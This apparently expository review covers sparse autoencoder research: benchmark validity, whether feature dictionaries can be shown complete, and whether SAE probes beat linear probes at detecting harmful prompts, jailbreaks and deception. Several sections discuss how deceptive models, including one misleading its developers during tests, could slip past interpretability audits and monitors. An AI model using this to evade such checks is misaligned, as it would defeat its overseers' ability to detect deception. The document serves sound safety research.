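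The abstract reports that the crippled SAEs match ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90, though the main text gives 0.88 for the crippled SAE), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The crippled SAEs' interpretability and editing scores come from the one with a nearly frozen decoder, while their probing score comes from the one with a fully frozen decoder, probed with a single latent. No single crippled SAE came that close to the ordinary ones on all three measures.

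The nearly frozen decoder is also less restricted than it sounds, because its latents can still learn a good deal about a feature. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can reach a similarity of 0.6 with any feature at right angles to that point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of at most 0.31 with such a feature. The causal editing score then fell to 0.68 and the single-latent probing score to 0.64. These losses are modest, so the objection weakens their result but doesn't overturn it.

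On the editing test, an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would get no credit for the intended fact and full credit for the others. In a later layer of Gemma, the ordinary SAEs scored 0.51 and the crippled ones 0.49 to 0.51. Neither did noticeably better than no edit, so their similar scores there are very weak evidence about what either had learned.

Even so, the experiment seriously weakens these scores as evidence that an SAE has learned the model's features. If an SAE with random decoder directions gets 0.69 on a test, a score of 0.72 can't establish that another SAE has found those features. The random SAE may score this high partly because it has so many latents. Among tens of thousands, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, and sparse probing selects those.

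This doesn't mean that ordinary SAEs learn nothing. Across two designs, three model layers and several kinds of freezing, they had significantly higher explained variance than the frozen versions in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better on single-latent probing in 21 and on causal editing in 20. With only three runs per SAE, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the two perform equally well. Korznikov and colleagues have also become more cautious. An earlier abstract of the paper gave a recovery rate of 9 per cent for SAEs in general and concluded that they "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The revised version limits the low rate to three of the four designs and describes the findings as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

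### Is automated interpretation to blame?

In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso replies that Heap and colleagues more likely showed that automated interpretation "is still pretty bad". He expects it to improve as AI systems learn to write more specific descriptions. Garriga-Alonso, one of the two creators of SynthSAEBench, concedes that SAEs did not help his own interpretability research but thinks their critics have overcorrected.

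Good evidence supports his diagnosis. Heap and colleagues trained some badly undersized SAEs on Pythia-1B, with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four active at a time. Their explained variance was clearly low, but their interpretability scores were close to those of the normal SAEs, which had 32 times as many latents.

The usual test is also easier than the task people want descriptions for. Half of the test passages activate the latent, but most latents fire rarely in ordinary text, so false alarms far outnumber correct ones, as they do with rare dangers. If a latent fires on one passage in a thousand, a description that correctly classifies 90 per cent of the passages that activate it and 90 per cent of those that don't scores 0.90 on the test, but more than 99 per cent of its positive predictions on ordinary text are wrong. The test would be harder if the passages that don't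 activate the latent resembled those that do, instead of being chosen at random.

But better descriptions can't fully solve the problem, because sparse probing and causal editing don't use descriptions, and the crippled SAEs still scored fairly close to the fully trained ones on both. The reply answers Heap and colleagues' results better than it answers Korznikov and colleagues' results.

### Testing the tests

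Researchers who propose a new SAE design usually compare it with others on SAEBench, a public benchmark suite (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025). *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six of its scores. Chanin computed each score repeatedly on the same SAE, tracked how the score changed during training, and, where possible, compared it with how well SAEs actually recovered features on SynthSAEBench.

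Two of the scores failed badly. Spurious correlation removal is a standard version of the experiment in which Marks and colleagues removed gender from a classifier of professions. It measures how much of a classifier's bias disappears when researchers delete the latents most linked to the irrelevant concept. Chanin constructed a perfect SAE, with the true directions and strengths, and it scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on this test. When 500 latents were deleted instead of the usual ten, better SAEs tended to get lower scores, with a rank correlation of −0.64. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether deleting the latents for one class, such as a profession, harms the classifier for that class more than the others. At its usual setting, it had almost no correlation with true recovery. With 500 latents deleted, both scores fell as training went on, wrongly suggesting that training made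 the SAEs worse. Chanin recommends against using either score.

Five runs of automated interpretation on one SAE gave an average score of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. This shows only that the score is repeatable. Chanin couldn't test whether it is valid, because artificial features have no meaning for a language model to describe.

Sparse probing did better. Its rank correlation with the true recovery of directions was between 0.48 and 0.87 on artificial concepts that the SAEs could be expected to cover at least in part. But its scores saturate. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE identified single features with more than 99 per cent accuracy, although the average similarity between their latents and the matching features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The most reliable score in the audit was a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. With a single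 latent and one run per SAE, the newer version can reliably detect a difference of 0.004 between two SAEs, while the older one can only detect differences of at least 0.035. Korznikov and colleagues used the older version and found a gap of about 0.03 between ordinary and frozen SAEs.

Small improvements in design are harder still to detect. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each, and on many of the scores a different variant did best in each round. Only seven of 34 measurements clearly separated the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction, which the tests on artificial data had already shown to be a poor guide to features. Some of the progress reported on SAEBench may therefore be luck. Chanin did not audit the absorption test, which he had helped to build, because it diagnoses one fault rather than overall quality. His results therefore neither confirm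 nor undermine the evidence that newer designs reduce absorption.

Korznikov and colleagues propose that anyone who claims a new SAE has learned meaningful features should also train the three frozen versions on the same data, with several random seeds, and report the gap on every score. Each of their SAEs took about 12 hours to train on a single GPU, so this check takes little compute for small open models.

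## Can anyone show that the list of features is complete?

A dictionary could leave out some of a model's features even if every latent in it matched one. This matters most to an auditor who wants to rule out a problem by arguing that "no deception latent fired, so the model did not deceive". That argument holds only if the dictionary is complete in three senses.

### Why silence is weak evidence

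A list of features can be complete in three senses. The first is coverage, which means that the dictionary has a latent for every concept the model uses. Without it, the model can deceive using a concept that has no latent, and nothing fires. The second is sensitivity, which means that each latent fires whenever its concept is present. Without it, a deception latent can exist but stay at zero while the model deceives, as happens when a more specific latent has absorbed part of its direction. The third is accurate labelling, which means that each latent's description covers everything the latent responds to and does. Without it, a latent can fire during deception but be described as "polite refusals", so the auditor ignores it.

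Suppose the dictionary has a 90 per cent chance of containing a latent for the kind of deception in question, the latent would fire 90 per cent of the time, and its label would mention deception 90 per cent of the time. An auditor would then notice 0.9³, or 73 per cent, of deceptive models. Suppose also that the auditor initially gave a model a 10 per cent chance of being deceptive, and that honest models never trigger the latent. Finding no sign of deception would lower that chance to about 3 per cent. But if the dictionary had only a 10 per cent chance of containing the latent, the same result would lower it only to 9.3 per cent. How much the auditor learns from finding nothing therefore depends on probabilities that are very hard to measure for deception.

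Poor sensitivity is hard to tell apart from poor labelling. Templeton and colleagues note that many latents may represent something more specific than their examples reveal. If a latent labelled "deception" does not activate during a lie, it may have failed to detect the lie, or it may only ever have represented betrayal in fiction. A label can also be too narrow. In *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, describes some latents in small Pythia models that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in his test sentences. Their strongest examples in ordinary text suggested a more specific role.

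### Looking for known concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues tested coverage by choosing concepts that Claude 3 Sonnet knew and looking for their latents. They gave the model a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet described each latent, and a human rater judged whether any description singled out the concept. A description of mid-century physicists, "especially" Feynman, was just specific enough to count, but one of mid-century physicists "such as" Feynman was not.

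The model could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. In the dictionary of 34 million latents, the researchers found latents for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs.

They then took 100 to 200 names from each of four families (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and compared coverage with how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a latent, while rarely mentioned ones did not. In all four families, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent at a similar frequency, slightly below one divided by the number of live latents (those that fired at least once in a large sample). This cut-off was roughly one token in a million for the smallest dictionary, one in 2.7 million for the middle one and one in 12 million for the largest. The largest dictionary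 had 32 times as many latents as the smallest but covered concepts only about 11 times rarer, because 65 per cent of its latents were dead.

The test may have been too strict, since it considered only five latents per concept and relied on descriptions written by a model. The reconstruction may also preserve a concept that has no latent of its own. The researchers point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, though this is little help to an auditor who reads latents one at a time. The test was lenient in another respect, because a latent had to fire on only one prompt. A borough could therefore pass even if its latent missed most mentions of it.

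### Concepts that appear once in a billion tokens

Templeton and colleagues extrapolate that a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. If activations have 10,000 numbers and each latent has an encoder direction and a decoder direction, a billion latents would require 20 trillion parameters. Bricken and colleagues thought that an SAE with a thousandth as many parameters might cost more to train than the model itself.

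Limited data is another obstacle. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations. A concept that appears once per billion tokens would appear about eight times in that data, while Arabic script appears about 10 million times. Eight examples are very few to learn a direction from. Getting even 10,000 examples of the rare concept would take 10 trillion tokens.

Even if training did produce a latent for such a concept, researchers could easily overlook it. A latent that fired once in a billion tokens would have about a 1 per cent chance of firing in the 10 million tokens that Templeton and colleagues sampled to identify dead latents, so they would almost certainly have counted it as dead.

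Deception in general is not a rare subject, and the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries had several latents related to it. But the form that worries safety researchers, such as a model misleading its own developers during a test, may be rare. The text used to train those SAEs didn't include conversations in the format people use with Claude. Adding such conversations is an obvious improvement, but it makes a concept more common only if the conversations contain it.

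### What a spot check can prove

Suppose an auditor draws 100 concepts at random from a long list and finds a latent for every one. If *q* is the share of the whole list that has no latent, the chance of this result is (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound on *q* is the value at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-q)^{100}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad q=1-0.05^{1/100}\approx 0.03$$

So the auditor can be fairly confident that no more than about 3 per cent of the listed concepts lack a latent. On a list of a million concepts, up to about 30,000 could still lack one. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million successful checks.

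Checking more concepts can't solve the main problem, which is that the bound applies only to the list they were drawn from. Cities and chemical elements are easy to list, but nobody has a list of the ways a model might represent misleading its developers. In a sample of common chemical elements, almost all would have passed the check on Claude 3 Sonnet, but that result would not have predicted coverage of London boroughs, let alone of concepts that people have no word for. The sampling method matters too, because picking random words from ordinary text favours common concepts, which are the most likely to have latents.

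### Can activations determine the features at all?

A mathematical guarantee might show that the list is complete, even if no list of concepts is long enough to check it against. Features are identifiable if the activations fit only one set of directions and strengths, apart from trivial changes such as reordering. If the features are identifiable, a good training method with enough data could in principle recover all of them. But *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists as an open problem that current ways of breaking a network into parts lack solid theoretical foundations. Recovery theorems do exist, but they depend on specific assumptions about the data, as *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) observes.

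*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the best possible SAE recovers every feature if three conditions hold. Features must be so sparse that two are almost never present at once, the SAE must have at least as many latents as there are features, and no two feature directions may have a positive dot product. The three directions 120 degrees apart in the introduction satisfy the last condition, and the ReLU there recovered a single feature exactly, but not two at once. Real models are far from meeting these conditions. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet had up to about 300 latents active on a token. The last condition also allows at most 2*n* features in a space of *n* dimensions, which is only 4,608 features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B.

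*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a more general result. It allows several features at once, up to a limit, and more features than dimensions, and the number of features doesn't have to be known beforehand. However, it requires at least as many data points as features, and it identifies the smallest set of features that explains the data, while a model may well use a larger set.

Some features can't be separated however much data there is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if two features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably tell them apart without further assumptions. For example, features for "someone is evaluating the model" and "exam-style formatting" might always occur together in an SAE's training data, and at the same strength. A single latent for their sum would reconstruct both perfectly. Its top examples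 would all be exams, so an auditor would probably label it as formatting.

Even with the right dictionary, sensitivity has its own identifiability problem. For example, suppose four latents lie in a plane, with directions at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees, and an activation of length 1 lies at 45 degrees. The latents at 0 and 90 degrees reconstruct it exactly with strengths of 0.71 each, and so do the ones at 30 and 60 degrees with strengths of 0.52 each. Both pairs are equally good solutions for a TopK SAE that allows two active latents. If the latent at 0 degrees represents deception, one encoder could therefore activate it while another with the same dictionary does not.

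*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that dictionaries with this kind of ambiguity exist. It also gives conditions under which separate training runs must arrive at nearly the same dictionary and the same active latents. Roughly, the SAE must reconstruct activations closely, no two latents may always fire together, and the latents active on any two inputs must be nearly at right angles to one another. Such agreement between runs is necessary for recovering the true concepts but doesn't prove recovery, which nobody can measure without knowing those concepts.

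To see how close real SAEs come, Nelson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, with 4,096 latents and 40 active on each token. After they matched the latents of two runs, the paired directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81. But on a typical token, only about 23 of the 40 active latents in one run matched an active latent in the other. A design with a more powerful encoder gave almost perfect agreement on the simpler of two artificial datasets, but did slightly worse than TopK on Pythia. Simply allowing latents to have negative strengths raised the number of matches to about 31.

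Barez and colleagues describe a more drastic approach, in which researchers train the language model together with its SAE and push the latents' directions towards right angles to one another. This makes the decomposition much closer to unique, but it changes the model. An auditor could draw conclusions only about the altered model, so a company would have to deploy that version for the audit to apply.

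### Does a complete list exist?

The recovery theorems assume that there is a true list to recover. Smith questions this assumption, which he calls the strong feature hypothesis. It holds that a model represents everything it computes with as directions, and that each direction stands for something a person can understand on its own. If both were true, a large enough catalogue would fully describe the model, and someone could check it for safety one entry at a time. Smith accepts that many concepts have directions, but he argues that this is poor evidence that all of them do.

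One of his objections is that the world isn't divided into simple concepts. "Dog" could be one feature or a combination of breeds, and nothing determines which a model should use. Another is that some parts of a computation have no meaning outside it. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. A researcher who looked only at the texts that activated a feature like this would struggle to label it.

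His most important objection, which he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can know or pursue something without representing it explicitly. When the chess program AlphaZero prefers one move to another after a long search, the choice must be recorded somewhere, but the reason may be spread across the whole search. Many animals behave as if they aimed to maximise their descendants, although nothing inside them represents that goal. Similarly, a language model might mislead people through many small habits, none of which is related to deception on its own, and then even a perfect dictionary would have no latent for deception.

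The missing latents for London boroughs are evidence of undiscovered features only if the model represents each borough as a direction. If it stores some of this knowledge in another way, training a larger dictionary may never reveal those features, or may produce latents that only memorise examples. An SAE with a latent for every data point would reconstruct all the data without explaining any of it.

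Readers commenting on the essay asked what would count against the hypothesis. One answer was a mechanism that has a clear function but is hard to describe in terms of directions. A reader suggested that the layers of neurons in every language model are such mechanisms. Supporters could keep the hypothesis by defining "feature" more loosely, but then a dictionary of directions would no longer be a list of features, and the hypothesis would be useless to an auditor.

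A better reply is that models may represent deliberate deception explicitly. Someone who plans a lie has to keep track of what is true and what the listener believes, and it would be surprising if a model did this without representing either. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda guesses that important capabilities, including deception, belong to the cleaner, more interpretable part of a model, though he says he can't be sure. He still thinks that proving the absence of deception circuits "seems incredibly hard".

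Smith, who worked on SAEs himself, makes an argument that doesn't count against using them to find examples of worrying behaviour, because that requires only that some concepts have directions. The argument also doesn't show that deception lacks a direction. But anyone who claims that a full catalogue of features would prove a model safe has to defend the strong hypothesis, and the evidence so far supports only the weaker one.

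### What researchers can verify

For a concept that someone can name, researchers can measure a latent's sensitivity by comparing it with a linear probe, as Chanin and colleagues did with first letters. The estimated miss rate is the share of the probe's correct detections on which the latent doesn't activate. This estimate depends on the labelled examples. If labelled examples of lying include no lies by omission, both the probe and the latent may miss such lies, and the comparison won't reveal it.

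Researchers can also test coverage by planting concepts in a model. Sharkey and colleagues discuss "model organisms", which are models given a known property so that researchers can check an interpretation against it. If a team plants 20 such properties and the SAE has a latent for each, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share it would miss is about 14 per cent. As with the spot check, this bound applies only to properties like the planted ones, and planting usually involves many training examples, which makes a property easier to find. Researchers could reduce this bias by planting invented facts at different frequencies, from one token in a million to one in a billion, and checking at what frequency the SAE stops having latents for them. That would test the extrapolation from Claude 3 Sonnet on concepts whose frequency is known exactly.

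Labels are harder to verify, because a latent may behave differently in a context that nobody has tried. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that examines the 1,000 latents most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that causes deception, and declares the model safer. Unexamined latents with harmless descriptions could still contribute to deception. The survey calls this kind of false confidence perhaps the most insidious risk of interpretability. It also points out that an SAE is a separate network that only approximates the model, so a mechanism missing from the SAE may still exist in the model.

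Even thorough work on small networks has turned out to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues give the example of networks trained to combine the elements of a mathematical group. In 2023, researchers published an explanation of how the networks did this. Others argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed a different one, and a third team found in 2025 that both explanations were missing something.

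The survey therefore recommends that auditors report how much they examined and with what tools, and back up the result with behavioural and adversarial tests. For example, an auditor should write that no deception circuit was found among the components with the top 10 per cent of attribution scores, not that none exists. This is good advice but hard to follow completely. An auditor could report having checked all 12 million live latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, but couldn't say what share of the model's features that was. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features there were, or of "how we'd know we got all of them".

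## Do sparse autoencoders detect known dangers better than simpler methods?

When researchers have labelled examples of a danger, they can build one detector from an SAE's latents and another from the raw activations, then count the mistakes each makes. Several groups have done this since 2024, mostly with linear probes as the simpler method, and the probes have usually made fewer mistakes.

### Why a few latents might generalise better

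A linear probe is hard to beat on prompts like those in its training data. But attackers keep inventing new prompts, and a probe may have learned accidental patterns that don't hold for them. Suppose every harmful prompt in the training data is an instruction and every harmless one is a question. The model has one feature for harm and another for questions, at right angles and each with strength 1. In those two directions, the harmful prompts have the activation (1, 0) and the harmless ones (0, 1). The smallest weights that give harmful prompts a score of 1 and harmless ones a score of −1 are (1, −1), so the probe relies on the absence of a question as much as on harm. A harmful question has the activation (1, 1) and scores 0, halfway between harmful and harmless.

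An SAE probe, a classifier whose inputs are the strengths of latents, could do better. If it uses only a latent for harm, it classifies the harmful question correctly. Researchers hoped that restricting a probe to a few meaningful latents would favour concepts such as harm over accidental patterns. But the probe could still rely on a latent for questions, which separates the training prompts equally well.

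Early results from Anthropic were encouraging. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024) trained detectors for prompts about biological weapons. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. On prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, the detector trained on SAE latents scored 0.96 and the one trained on raw activations scored 0.90. However, the SAE's training data included a lot of extra biology text, and on human-written prompts the detector using Claude 3 Sonnet's raw activations did slightly better than the one using SAE latents. The researchers called raw activations a strong baseline and asked readers to treat the work like preliminary results at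 a lab meeting.

They also found a latent for academic formatting instructions that their SAE probe counted as evidence of harmlessness. When they added requests for things like an abstract and keywords to 300 harmful prompts, both kinds of detector classified almost all of them as harmless. The latent had revealed a weakness in the training data, but the SAE probe was still vulnerable to it.

### Google DeepMind's test

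Google DeepMind's interpretability team reasoned that if SAEs could ever help with ambitious goals such as detecting deceptive alignment, they should already do something useful that other tools could not. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tested this by using probes to detect harmful intent in user prompts. They expected linear probes to do well on familiar prompts and SAE probes to outperform them on unfamiliar ones.

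Their training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca, both public datasets. They disguised some of the harmful requests with four jailbreaks, such as telling the model to play a character who would comply. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for instance by asking only for the text's word count. They labeled each prompt by what the user wanted, so a disguised request counted as harmful even if the model answered it.

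The unfamiliar prompts came from other datasets, including one of requests that sound toxic but are not. They used two jailbreaks that were not in the training data and two new ways of making a prompt harmless, such as asking the model to repeat the text in capitals. There were 4,046 training prompts and 3,850 unfamiliar ones. All the detectors took their input from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

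The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single SAE latent could fit the training data well. SAE probes with about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

To see whether the SAE had discarded useful information, they also trained linear probes on its reconstructions. A probe's score on an activation is

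$$w\cdot x+b=(w\cdot\hat{x}+b)+w\cdot(x-\hat{x})$$

so a probe that reads only the reconstruction *x̂* loses whatever part of the error lies along its direction *w*. On familiar prompts this cost about 0.002 of AUC, but on unfamiliar ones it cost 0.048. An AUC of 0.999 means that the detector ranks about one pair of prompts in a thousand the wrong way round, while 0.951 means about one pair in twenty. The information that the SAE had lost therefore mattered mostly on new attacks, and a better way of choosing latents could not have recovered it.

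The researchers suspected that the Gemma Scope SAEs had been trained on too little conversation, because their training data did not include the model's own replies to users. Training new SAEs on chat data and training the existing ones further on it worked about equally well, and each closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Neither resetting some of the latents before the extra training nor adding the detection task's prompts to the SAE's training data made a significant difference. With the improved SAEs, using only the reconstruction still lowered AUC by 0.039 on unfamiliar prompts.

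Smith and his colleagues could not say exactly why the SAE probes did worse, but they suspected a mixture of causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help a sparse probe much. The SAE may have missed some of the relevant concepts or learned them badly. It may also have represented accidental patterns as clearly as the real signal, like the question latent in the earlier example.

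A real question latent appeared in an early version of the experiment. It responded to question marks and was one of the latents that best separated the two datasets, because only Alpaca contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. They acknowledge that these fixes also helped the linear probe, so the scores understate what the SAE contributed. They also think they could have found the same differences without an SAE, given more time.

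The team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority and suggested that the field was "over-invested" in them. Other studies also influenced this decision, including some in which SAEs failed to remove knowledge from models or steer them better than simpler methods could. The researchers still expected SAEs to be helpful for exploring puzzling behaviour, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 that December.

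### A test on 113 datasets

A single task might suit SAEs badly, so *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), published at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested them on 113 datasets. The tasks ranged from easily stated ones, such as recognising basketball players, to subtle ones, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on a front page. Two of the five authors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, had also worked on DeepMind's test, so the studies are not entirely independent.

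The researchers tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already had good tools. For each dataset, they trained five kinds of classifier on raw activations, including logistic regression (a standard linear probe) and small neural networks. They selected the one that did best on validation data and recorded its AUC on test data. Then they repeated the process with SAE probes as an added option. With plenty of balanced training data, they selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, but the average test score fell slightly. Adding an option can lower the score because a method sometimes does best on validation data by luck and then does worse on test data.

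They then tried four conditions in which a probe might need help:

- **Scarce data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Class imbalance:** between 5 and 95 per cent of the examples contained the concept.
- **Label noise:** up to half of the training labels were wrong.
- **Shifted data:** on eight tasks, the test examples differed from the training ones, for instance by being in another language.

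With scarce or imbalanced data, adding SAE probes to the methods to choose from made no meaningful difference on average. Validation data is a poor guide when its labels are wrong or the test data differs from it, so in those two conditions the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. Logistic regression did better on average in both.

A latent can fail on text that its description seems to cover. One described as responding to mentions of living rooms identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because it did not fire on the French phrase at all. A company monitoring several languages would not have learned this from the description. The researchers also had a language model remove latents that seemed irrelevant to the task. This raised the AUC by 0.024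 on the living-room task and 0.052 on another, far less than the change in data had lowered it. Irrelevant latents were therefore only a small part of the problem, and the relevant ones often failed to generalise.

Kantamneni and colleagues also examined why Anthropic's results had looked better. Their own probes had read only the last token of a prompt, while Anthropic's best SAE probes used each latent's maximum strength over all the tokens. When they did the same on 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes beat the alternatives rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. They then gave the raw-activation probes a comparable way to use the whole prompt:

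$$\text{score}=\sum_t a_t\,(v\cdot x_t),\qquad a_t=\frac{e^{q\cdot x_t}}{\sum_s e^{q\cdot x_s}}$$

This attention probe learns one direction, *v*, to detect the concept and another, *q*, to weight each token. When the probe was included among the alternatives, the share fell to 8.7 per cent. Anthropic had instead taken the maximum of each number in the raw activations, which works poorly as a baseline because individual numbers in the residual stream need not mean anything. Much of the apparent advantage of SAEs had come from comparing them with a weak baseline.

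Detection trended slightly upward across eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024, the last of them Matryoshka, but the trend was not statistically significant. The researchers did not present their results as a judgment on SAEs in general, and noted that even a model's true features might give probes only a small advantage.

### What later tests found

Most results from 2026 also favor simpler methods. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) of the security company Zenity used 18 datasets containing a total of 105,000 harmless prompts, jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads). Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested the detectors on it. On Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe scored 0.912 on the held-out datasets, while an SAE probe scored 0.838. The linear probe scored 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets.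 The SAE probe read an earlier layer than the linear probe, but a linear probe on that earlier layer was about as accurate, so the choice of layer probably does not explain the gap.

Fomin also measured how much each latent's importance depended on a particular dataset:

$$r_j=\min_i\frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Here *w<sub>j</sub>* is the classifier's weight on latent *j*, and *w<sub>j</sub>*<sup>(−*i*)</sup> is that weight when dataset *i* is left out. If a weight of 2 falls to 0.2 without one dataset, *r<sub>j</sub>* is at most 0.1, and the latent was probably responding to that dataset rather than to an attack. Between 28 and 44 per cent of the most important latents were shortcuts of this kind, so restricting a probe to latents does not stop it from learning accidental patterns.

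*Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* (Rahman, 2026) reports the largest gaps, from testing four models on SAEGuardBench, a jailbreak detection benchmark. Linear probes on raw activations scored between 0.867 and 1.000, and SAE probes between 0.477 and 0.949. Rahman attributes the difference to SAE training, which discards low-variance directions even when they distinguish safe prompts from unsafe ones. The results fit DeepMind's, but the study is a single-author preprint, and its SAE score of 0.477 on Llama 3.1 8B is suspicious. That is slightly worse than guessing, while Fomin's SAE probe reached 0.838 on the same model under a demanding test. The datasets differ, but a score below chance may reflect a poor SAE or a problem with the set-up. On the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, the gap was only about 0.05. The benchmark therefore adds some support for linear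 probes but is poor evidence of how large their advantage is.

Neither SAE probes nor linear probes detect deception reliably yet. Smith and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting deception. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) found that the two performed similarly on Gemma 2 27B, and that both struggled with kinds of lie that differed from the training examples. In the paper's tests on raw activations from another model, Mistral Small, a linear probe averaged an AUC of 0.47 over four kinds of lie, while probes trained on the kind of lie being tested averaged 0.93. Most of the difficulty seems to come from the choice of training examples, which an SAE does not fix. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) likewise recommends a separate probe for each type of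 deception.

Linear probes do not always perform as well as the near-perfect one in DeepMind's test. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and that a threshold chosen on one dataset did not work on another. Even when linear probes beat SAE probes, they can raise too many false alarms for a company to use them.

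### An SAE monitor in production

The clearest success comes from Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector for names, addresses, telephone numbers and email addresses in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. The detector had to work on real messages, but the developers trained it only on artificial ones to protect customers' privacy. They ran Llama 3.1 8B alongside the main model and trained classifiers on Llama's activations and on SAE latents.

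On real messages, the SAE probe found more of the personal data than any probe on raw activations, including attention probes. Rakuten put the SAE probe into use, and Goodfire calls this the first known commercial use of SAEs for monitoring a language model. A smaller language model fine-tuned for the task did as well as the SAE probe when a detector had to mark exactly where each item began and ended, and did better than the probe when marking half of an item was enough.

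Goodfire suggests several reasons why its results differ from earlier ones. Its detector judged individual tokens instead of whole prompts, and the change from artificial to real messages may have been larger than the shifts in other studies. Its SAE had eight latents for each number in the activation, while earlier studies mostly used 32, so it may have split concepts less. Many of the messages were in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 does not officially support. On the artificial data, SAE probes did better in Japanese and mixed-language tests but not on English alone. Goodfire has not established which of these differences mattered.

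This is evidence that an SAE probe can be the best probe for a job. But it comes from Goodfire, which sells interpretability, and outsiders cannot repeat the test because the customers' messages are private. Personal data is also a more concrete target than harmful intent or deception. Goodfire reports that the detector cost 10 to 500 times less than asking a large language model to judge each message, but that saving comes from reading a small model's activations, which ordinary probes also do.

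### Do these experiments test SAEs at all?

Sam Marks, the first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, objected to the conclusions DeepMind drew from its published results. He argued that even an SAE that perfectly decomposed a model's activations might not produce sparse probes that generalised much better than ordinary ones. In his view, the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts. If they don't, that is evidence against interpretability more broadly, but only weak evidence about SAEs in particular.

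Nanda replied to Marks that the detection results were only one reason the team changed direction. The others were absorption, missing features and the shortage of successful uses elsewhere. He also thought that if researchers justify SAEs on practical grounds, SAEs should help with tasks people care about. A small gap between SAEs and simpler methods would not have troubled him, but the gap the team found suggested to him that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

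Marks is right about the hypothesis, and Smith and colleagues themselves wrote that they had become less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. But the probes on reconstructions used every latent and still did worse. That result counts against the SAEs themselves, because it does not depend on whether sparse classifiers generalise better. The dispute matters little to someone choosing a detector today, because the linear probe did better whatever the reason.

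A reader of the post objected on different grounds, that a model may have its own concept that is close to harmful intent but not identical to what the data's labellers had in mind. An SAE that found this concept faithfully would score worse than a probe trained on the human labels. The reader suggested testing whether latents predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request, which would be a fairer test of how well an SAE describes the model.

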